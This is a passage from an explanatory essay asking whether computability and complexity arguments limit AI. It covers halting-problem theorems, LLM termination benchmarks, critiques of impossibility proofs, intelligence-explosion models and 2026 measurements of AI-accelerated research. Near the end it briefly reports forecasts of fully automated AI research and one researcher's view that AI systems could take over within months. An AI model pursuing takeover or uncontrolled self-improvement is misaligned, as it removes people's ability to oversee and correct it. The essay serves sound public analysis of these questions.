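The people in this theorem assume that $A$ is accurate, which $A$ itself is not allowed to do. Their trust may come from a proof, from testing or from both, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that it may be mistaken. $A$ could make the same argument in the form "if I am accurate, this program always halts", but that is not one of the three permitted answers. A second machine that trusts $A$ could answer the question just as people do, so the theorem separates a system from those who trust it, whether they are people or machines.

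We can also put a person in $A$'s place. Suppose a mathematician, Alice, never makes a false claim about programs, her colleagues trust her, and a program can simulate her reasoning. The Gödel program built from this simulation always halts. Alice can't say so without being wrong, but her colleagues can prove it from their trust in her. By the paper's definition, Alice does not reason at human level.

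Real mathematicians make mistakes, so they aren't accurate in this sense. The main theorem doesn't rule out a machine that also makes mistakes and matches them. Panigrahy and Sharan say they don't aim to show that human reasoning is strictly superior, and that a system limited by their theorem could still solve a vast number of interesting cases. Training the system to recognise its own Gödel program doesn't remove the limit, because the improved system has a new Gödel program.

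### Infinitely many errors

Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that computability theory makes false answers unavoidable for language models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) presents several theorems of this kind. According to one, any computable model that answers yes or no to every question of the form "Does this program halt on this input?" must be wrong about infinitely many of them. If it made only finitely many errors, a list of corrections could fix them all, and the corrected model would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The same reasoning applies to a filter for an undecidable policy.

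Another theorem applies diagonalisation to a list of models $h_0, h_1, \dots$ and a list of questions $s_0, s_1, \dots$. It defines the correct answer to $s_i$ to be different from $h_i$'s answer, so every model is wrong at least once. Mohsin and colleagues strengthen this to infinitely many errors per model, but their printed proof contains a mistake. It chooses the correct answer to $s_k$ to differ from the answer of the model numbered $k \bmod (k+1)$, which is always $k$, so it guarantees only one error per model. The proof works if we go through the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on, which returns to every model infinitely often. But the "correct" answers are chosen only to contradict the models, and there is no reason to expect anyone to ask such questions.

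These theorems would limit AI in practice only if the errors were common among questions people ask. An infinite set can be very sparse. For example, there are infinitely many powers of two, but only 20 among the first million whole numbers. Errors on the halting problem can be rare too. Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved in 2006 that for Turing machines whose tape is infinite in only one direction, a program can decide halting for a share of machines that approaches 100% as the number of states grows. Most such machines soon run off the end of the tape, but the problem remains undecidable because of the few that don't.

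The halting theorem also doesn't limit a model's accuracy on other subjects. A model could be wrong about infinitely many programs and still name every capital city correctly. If questions have a maximum length, a finite table can hold all the right answers. The theorem also rules out only a method that always answers yes or no correctly. A model that runs each program for a million steps, then answers "it halts" if the program has stopped and "don't know" otherwise, never makes a false claim.

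Mohsin and colleagues add that a model of limited size can't store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts, such as the dates of obscure events. This limit is closer to the errors users see, but it also applies to people and encyclopaedias, and a model can look up facts it hasn't stored.

### How well language models predict halting

Mohsin and colleagues mention "Will this loop terminate?" as an undecidable question that users naturally ask. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models answer it for 2,328 programs written in C. The programs came from the 2025 International Competition on Software Verification, an annual contest for tools that analyse programs. About two thirds of the programs halt on every input, and the rest run forever on at least one.

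A model could answer that the program always halts, that it sometimes runs forever, or that it didn't know. If it said the program sometimes runs forever, it also had to prove it with a graph showing a cycle of program states that can repeat endlessly. In one program, for example, a variable starts between −5 and 5, and the loop never ends once the variable reaches 0. Separate software checked each graph.

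The competition's scoring punishes wrong answers heavily.

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct: always halts | 2 |
| Correct: sometimes runs forever, with a valid proof | 1 |
| Correct: sometimes runs forever, without a valid proof | 0 |
| Don't know | 0 |
| Wrong: sometimes runs forever | −16 |
| Wrong: always halts | −32 |

Answering "always halts" every time would be right for 65.6% of the programs but produce a large negative score. Sultan and colleagues therefore also had each model answer ten times and counted the result as "don't know" unless all its definite answers agreed.

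| Model | Score with ten answers | Programs without agreement | Valid proofs among correct "sometimes runs forever" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,520 | 3% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,448 | 8% | 40.7% |
| CWM | 3,129 | 22% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,895 | 23% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 546 | 30% | 27.3% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, would have come second and third in the competition, behind the specialised tool PROTON. Requiring agreement helped the weaker models most. With a single answer per program, Qwen3-32B scored 225 and GPT-4o scored −5,145. The comparison with the specialised tools isn't exact, because the tools had 15 minutes of ordinary processor time per program, while the models ran on much more expensive hardware.

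The models were much better at giving the right answer than at proving it. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program sometimes runs forever, it gave no valid proof nearly 60% of the time. Most of the rejected graphs had the right format but described something the program couldn't do. The scoring didn't require a proof when a program always halts, so the study doesn't measure whether the models could have given one.

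Program length and answer format explain part of the weakness. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a valid graph in 80% of attempts. When Sultan and colleagues asked instead for a formula for all the inputs on which the program runs forever, such as $x < 0$ and $y = 0$, the model was exactly right in 87% of attempts. On 40 harder programs, whose formulas involve products or squares, it was right in 77%. All models scored lower on longer programs, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several threads at once. Renaming the functions and variables made no difference, which is some evidence that the models hadn't simply memorised the answers.

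These results are compatible with the theorem about infinitely many errors. The competition supplies the correct answer for every program, so it leaves out programs whose behaviour nobody has been able to determine. Undecidability didn't prevent the models from coming close to the best specialised tools on programs that people can analyse.

### Can anyone model the brain?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument. Its main steps are:

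1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
2. This requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
3. The brain is a complex system, and no mathematical model can predict complex systems well enough.

Landgrebe and Smith compare their claim to the undecidability of the halting problem. But a Turing-style proof shows that any program for the task would lead to a contradiction, and Rapaport finds no such proof in their book. Their evidence for step 3 is that no *known* type of mathematics can model complex systems. To rule out future methods, they cite physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary revolution in mathematics would ever come. Rapaport objects that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either. He adds that a complex systems textbook cited by Landgrebe and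 Smith rejects the idea that such systems are incomprehensible.

Steps 1 and 2 are also doubtful, because AI doesn't need to copy a brain exactly. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which reproduces the internal process in detail, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. Human intelligence also varies, and a machine would only have to fall within that range. In his view, people manage with incomplete models of a complex world, so a machine could too. Engineers likewise build steam engines even though they can't predict everything that happens inside them.

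Landgrebe and Smith argue that even an approximate model of a complex system will fail, because its errors grow exponentially. This is a serious problem for predicting what one particular person will say next week. But a machine can hold a sensible conversation without predicting a particular person's words. Two people who start from the same situation will also soon say different things.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

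Engineers can train a program on examples of what people do instead of modelling the brain. But in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that this is intractable, meaning that the resources it requires grow astronomically as situations become more complex. They conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be only "decoys" that don't approximate human thinking.

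They imagine an engineer who can collect as many error-free examples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations and human behaviours. Her task is to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, that behaves like a person slightly more often than random guessing would:

$$p_A \ge \frac{r}{m} + \epsilon(n).$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability that $A$ responds to a randomly chosen situation as a person might, $n$ is the number of bits that describe a situation, and $r$ of the $m$ possible behaviours are suitable in each situation. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The program has to exceed that rate by a margin $\epsilon(n)$ that may shrink as $n$ grows, but no faster than some power such as $1/n^2$. If 2 of 8 behaviours are suitable and $n = 100$, a success rate of 25.01% would be enough. The engineer's method also needs only a modest chance of finding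 such a program.

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. We receive examples that each consist of a string $x$ and a bit $y$. We also know that either some short, fast program predicts $y$ perfectly from $x$, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which is the case. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem in NP. Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast learning method for the engineer's task would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

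1. Treat each $x$ as a situation and each $y$ as a behaviour, and run the learning method on the examples.
2. Test the program it finds on new examples.
3. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program does noticeably better than guessing, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, even randomised ones, as most researchers believe, then no such learning method exists.

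Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof's first step applies the learning method to data that may have nothing to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour could fail on those data without contradiction. The proof therefore excludes only methods that work for every distribution from which a program can quickly draw examples. Researchers have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are too hard to learn from examples. Van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion about AI requires human behaviour to be one of these hard cases, which they haven't proved.

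Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would "prove" that an easy task is intractable to learn. The proof uses no facts about human behaviour, so it would also apply to telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. It would be the same mistake to call a particular logic puzzle hard because logic puzzles in general are NP-complete. If every condition in the puzzle mentions at most two variables, a fast method exists.

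Van Rooij and colleagues argue that engineers face a harder task than the one in the theorem, because real data are incomplete and full of errors. But the theorem also makes its task harder by requiring success on every distribution, so the real task could still be easier.

Someone could try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. For example, people can encrypt messages with a secret key, and no learning method can predict the encrypted text from examples that leave out the key. But another person couldn't predict it either, so this failure wouldn't make a machine less human-like. If the examples include the key and the intermediate steps, the task may become easy. A more general repair would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has.

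How hard it is to learn something also depends on what the learner assumes before seeing any data. Convolutional networks, an older design for image recognition, learn from photographs relatively easily because their structure suits natural images. Children learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples, with brains that evolution has prepared for the task. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that engineers can't find equally suitable assumptions for general intelligence.

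*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which classifies sceptical arguments by the kind of computational limit they invoke, also treats the proof as flawed. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. They also make an argument that doesn't depend on the disputed step, which is that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable must show that a practical method for building it exists. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof of inevitability.

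## Do these results bear on forecasts of AI progress?

A forecast of AI progress usually gives a level of ability, a date by which systems will reach it, or a rate of improvement. A theorem can change the forecast only if it limits one of these, and the fact that a network always halts does not. For example, we can't judge how well a chess program plays from the fact that it always halts. A program that picks random legal moves always halts, and so would one that played perfectly by searching the whole game, which is finite.

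Counting networks doesn't help much with forecasting either. If a design's parameters take up $b$ bits, there are at most $2^b$ networks of that design. Since that number is finite and each network has a score on a fixed, reproducible test, every design has a maximum score on that test. But the maximum could be 30% or 100%.

For some tasks, the count does set a specific limit on what networks can do. Networks with 1,000 bits of parameters can reproduce at most $2^{1000}$ of the $2^{2000}$ possible records of 2,000 coin tosses, which is a tiny fraction of them. But this is a limit on memorising data that has no pattern, which most forecasts are not about.

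A more useful bound would connect a resource to a score, for example "no network trained with fewer than $10^{30}$ operations can score above 90% on this test". Suppose this were proved, and the largest training runs used $10^{27}$ operations and grew fourfold each year. They would take about five years to reach $10^{30}$, so no network could score above 90% before then. These numbers are invented, and none of the theorems discussed so far gives such a bound for a test of general ability. The limits on networks with a fixed number of layers come closest, because they concern particular tasks, but they apply to a single pass over sufficiently long inputs.

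### If intelligence gets harder to build

A better argument against rapid progress starts from computational hardness. It is a reply to an idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design an even better one, which could design a better one still, and so on. The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argued against this "intelligence explosion" in two posts in early 2014. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he wrote that interesting real-world problems get disproportionately harder as they get larger. In computational chemistry, even the fastest approximate methods take time proportional to $N^2$, where $N$ is the size of the problem, so doubling $N$ quadruples the work.

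Naam applies this to the design of minds by analogy. Suppose that building a machine of intelligence level $I$ takes effort proportional to $I^2$, and that a designer of level $L$ supplies effort proportional to $L$. With both constants set to 1, a designer of level 2 can build a machine of level $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, about 70% of the designer's own level. The 70% figure appears in Naam's original post.

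The calculation contradicts Naam's assumption that a team of level 1 has built a machine of level 2, because with these constants the team could build only a machine of level 1. The contradiction disappears if a builder of level $L$ produces a machine of level $2\sqrt{L}$. The machine of level 2 then builds one of level 2.83, which builds one of level 3.36. These improvements of 41% and 19% are in line with the figures in Naam's revised text. The levels approach 4 but never reach it, so every later machine is less than twice as intelligent as the first.

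For a general exponent $k$, the successor's level is $2L^{1/k}$, and for $k > 1$ the levels approach

$$2^{k/(k-1)}.$$

The last column of the table shows what happens if the available resources, such as computing power, also double with each new machine.

| Exponent $k$ | First four machines, fixed resources | Limit | First four machines, doubling resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | None | 2, 8, 64, 1,024 |
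| 1.1 | 2, 3.8, 6.7, 11.2 | 2,048 | 2, 7.1, 42, 393 |
| 1.5 | 2, 3.2, 4.3, 5.3 | 8 | 2, 5.0, 14.8, 48 |
| 2 | 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 | 4 | 2, 4, 8, 16 |
| 3 | 2, 2.5, 2.7, 2.8 | 2.8 | 2, 3.2, 4.7, 6.7 |

With fixed resources, every exponent above 1 leads to a limit, as Naam says. But the limit depends heavily on the exponent and can be very high. Even Naam's example ends with a machine four times as intelligent as the whole team that built the first one. While resources keep doubling, none of these exponents leads to a limit.

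The model also assumes that each designer starts from scratch. If designers can build on earlier work, the total effort adds up over the generations. With $k = 2$, the levels are then 2, 3.5, 5.1, 6.8 and so on, rising by nearly 2 each time without a ceiling. A post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) describes similarly slow growth under a different assumption. If the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of the current level, intelligence after time $T$ grows like $T \log T$, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. According to the post, diminishing returns of this kind are very plausible for machine design, but we can't know.

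The dispute therefore depends on the returns to research, $r$, which complexity theory doesn't provide. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines $r$ so that doubling the research input multiplies the output by $2^r$. If AI systems do the research, progress explodes when $r$ is above 1. In the model with accumulated effort, $r = 1/k$, so Naam's example has $r = 1/2$, and progress continues without exploding. We can't infer the value of $r$ for AI research from how long chemistry programs take to run.

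The model also contains no dates, since a generation could take a week or ten years. In his February 2014 reply to Naam, *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, the novelist William Hertling compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several quantities that nobody knows precisely.

### Which premises survive

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, breaks the general argument from hardness into steps. In shortened form, the premises are:

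1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are in difficult complexity classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger cases than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

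If all of these hold, and many AI systems together also make little difference, then AI will have only small effects. Gwern considers the argument valid but calls each of the five premises questionable or false.

The first premise is mistaken because a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easier in the cases that occur. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, is NP-hard, yet programs have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities. By 2007, researchers had also found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. An agent can also use a method that fails occasionally, specialise in the cases it meets, or change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow lines painted on the floor. Protein folding, one of Naam's examples of a hard problem, became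 much more tractable when DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the folded shapes from data without simulating every atom.

The first two premises remain plausible for tasks where someone needs an exact answer to a case designed to be hard. Breaking good encryption is probably such a task, and a more intelligent machine might be no better at it than a person. But as Gwern points out, real attackers usually steal the key or exploit a faulty program instead of solving the mathematical problem.

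Whether the third premise holds depends on how the difficulty grows with the size of the case, $n$. Complexity classes ignore constant factors, such as hardware speed. If a task takes $n^2$ steps, a computer that is a million times faster can handle cases 1,000 times as large in the same time. If it takes $2^n$ steps, the faster computer can only increase $n$ by about 20.

Some kinds of prediction behave like the second case. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) studies an object whose position follows the rule

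$$x_t = x_{t-1}^2 - 1.9,$$

with one step per second. Tiny errors in the starting position grow until the prediction is useless. Measuring the start a million times more accurately extended the useful forecast only from 49 to 74 seconds. In a second experiment, the chess program Stockfish chose moves in 100 half-finished games with different limits on its search. Beyond about half a million positions, each doubling of the search changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time.

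These results support the third premise for some tasks but count against the fourth. In a competition, a small advantage can be enough to win most of the prize. The same paper concedes that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70% of games. Gwern gives a similar example. The ratings of Magnus Carlsen at his peak and of Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016, imply that Komodo would win about 94% of single games between them and 99.8% of five-game matches (ignoring draws).

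Gwern disputes the fifth premise, arguing that advantages accumulate. An investor who earns one percentage point more than others each year ends up much richer. Software can also be copied, so even machines no more intelligent than people could change the world through their numbers. Diminishing returns are easier to defend in the case of adding copies. In an October 2026 post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviews experiments with many AI agents working in parallel. More agents solve many separate problems faster, but the gains on harder problems often shrink quickly. The data are limited, as Naam acknowledges, and many people credit a large group of agents with OpenAI's recent result on the Navier–Stokes equations.

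Diminishing returns are therefore plausible in many places, but they don't imply small effects. Gwern gives the example of a mouse, which has about 71 million neurons, and a person, who has about 86 billion. Each additional neuron probably contributes less than the one before, yet people changed the planet in a way mice did not. The reply shows only that hardness doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, not that one will happen. The earlier claim that human behaviour is intractable to learn leaves a similar gap between the worst case and the actual task.

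### Can a closed program add to its own information?

Another argument against self-improvement uses algorithmic information, which is complexity in the sense of Legg's theorems about predictors, the length of the shortest program. Let $p$ be a deterministic program that receives no input, and let $s_t$ be the contents of its memory after $t$ steps. We can describe $s_t$ completely by giving $p$ and the number $t$. If $K$ stands for algorithmic information, then

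$$K(s_t) \le K(p) + 2\log_2 t + c,$$

where $c$ is a small constant. For $t = 10^{18}$, the middle term is about 120 bits. However long the program rewrites itself, it can therefore hardly increase its own algorithmic information. The argument concludes that it can't become much more intelligent.

The inequality is correct, but algorithmic information doesn't measure skill. A string of a million random bits contains about a million bits of algorithmic information and can't do anything. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible continuation is short, so it contains very little, but in practice it would never finish choosing its first move. A program that chose equally good moves within a second would be far more useful, even if it contained no more information.

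DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, shows how much skill can come from a short description. It was given the rules of chess but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself. After each round of games, DeepMind's software adjusted the network's weights to make good moves more likely. If the random numbers come from a pseudorandom generator and the arithmetic is reproducible, the training program, the generator's seed and the length of training determine every weight. The finished network therefore has little more algorithmic information than the untrained one, yet it defeated Stockfish in a match of 1,000 games. Training used computing time to produce a fast way of choosing moves, which the inequality does not limit.

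The inequality does limit how general a closed program can become. By Legg's theorem, such a program can't turn itself into a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$ if $n$ is much larger than its own complexity.

A closed program also can't work out facts that don't follow from what it already contains, such as the results of an experiment. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, makes a more practical argument from this. Self-play works for chess and Go because the simulated game is the real game. A simulation of the physical world contains only what people already know, so an AI system would have to gather new data at the speed of real experiments. This may slow progress in medicine or robotics considerably, but it matters less in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers. An AI system that reads new data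 or runs experiments isn't a closed program, so the inequality doesn't apply to it.

### What the measurements show

Since the theorems don't settle the rate of progress, forecasters rely on measurements. One of the best known is the 50% time horizon from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR first estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 METR revised the set of tasks and found much faster growth since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the new rate at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

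The best models have since exceeded the range the test can measure reliably. When the longest measured horizon was 12 hours, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explained that this was close to the maximum the test could measure, because longer tasks are expensive to create and check. METR's May 2026 page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls values above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks. The chart therefore can't show whether progress among the newest models is speeding up or slowing down.

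Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures of ability and finds strong evidence in three of them that progress sped up after 2023. Two straight lines fit these three best, one for reasoning models and a lower one for other models, with the reasoning line roughly two to three times as steep. This suggests that a single change of method caused much of the acceleration, rather than each model speeding up the next.

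All the language models in these comparisons compute their answers through forward passes that always halt, so halting didn't prevent these gains, whatever eventually limits the models.

Benchmarks may exaggerate what AI models can do at work. Naam's September 2026 guest post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, examines OpenAI's data on research tasks inside the company. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that length changed little over the first seven months of the year. On METR's benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the same 80% success rate on tasks of about three hours.

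In November, Naam added newer figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and at nine minutes for Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave values 33 and 41 times as long.

Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which would keep the measured horizon short. But the gap is large enough that a long horizon on a benchmark is weak evidence that a model can do research alone for that long.

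### Is AI speeding up its own development?

In 2026 the argument about an intelligence explosion became partly a dispute about data from inside AI companies. The usual term is recursive self-improvement, though people use it for anything from programming assistants to systems that design their successors alone. Naam refers readers to Tom Cunningham's guide to these meanings. According to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the ability of successive systems may explode, the process may only multiply the speed of progress by some factor, or the gains may soon fizzle out.

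In June, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, and that the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. However, more code doesn't necessarily mean better models.

The most detailed outside examination is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

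METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It estimated very tentatively that about 80% of it came from the use of AI. At face value, these figures imply that AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in speed, and that without AI Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. Most of the help came from models assisting researchers rather than working alone.

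These estimates are uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if the data include other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further caveats from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

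Outsiders also can't check the main findings, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster.

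Naam's November post cites another explanation for the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR's finding about compute doesn't refute this, because compute is only one of the inputs. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Imas and Garicano also think new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years.

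Even if METR's figures are right, we can't tell from a factor of 1.9 whether an explosion will follow. A constant factor of 1.9 would compress ten years of progress into a little over five. An explosion would require each improvement in the models to increase the factor enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one. Naam estimates in his September post that the feedback would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he writes that he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

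Others read the same evidence very differently. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he puts the chance of fully automated AI research arriving in 2027 at somewhat less than even. He also reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

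Each of these forecasts depends on a current trend continuing, but growth that looks exponential often slows when it reaches a limit, as it does when bacteria fill their dish. METR found no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.
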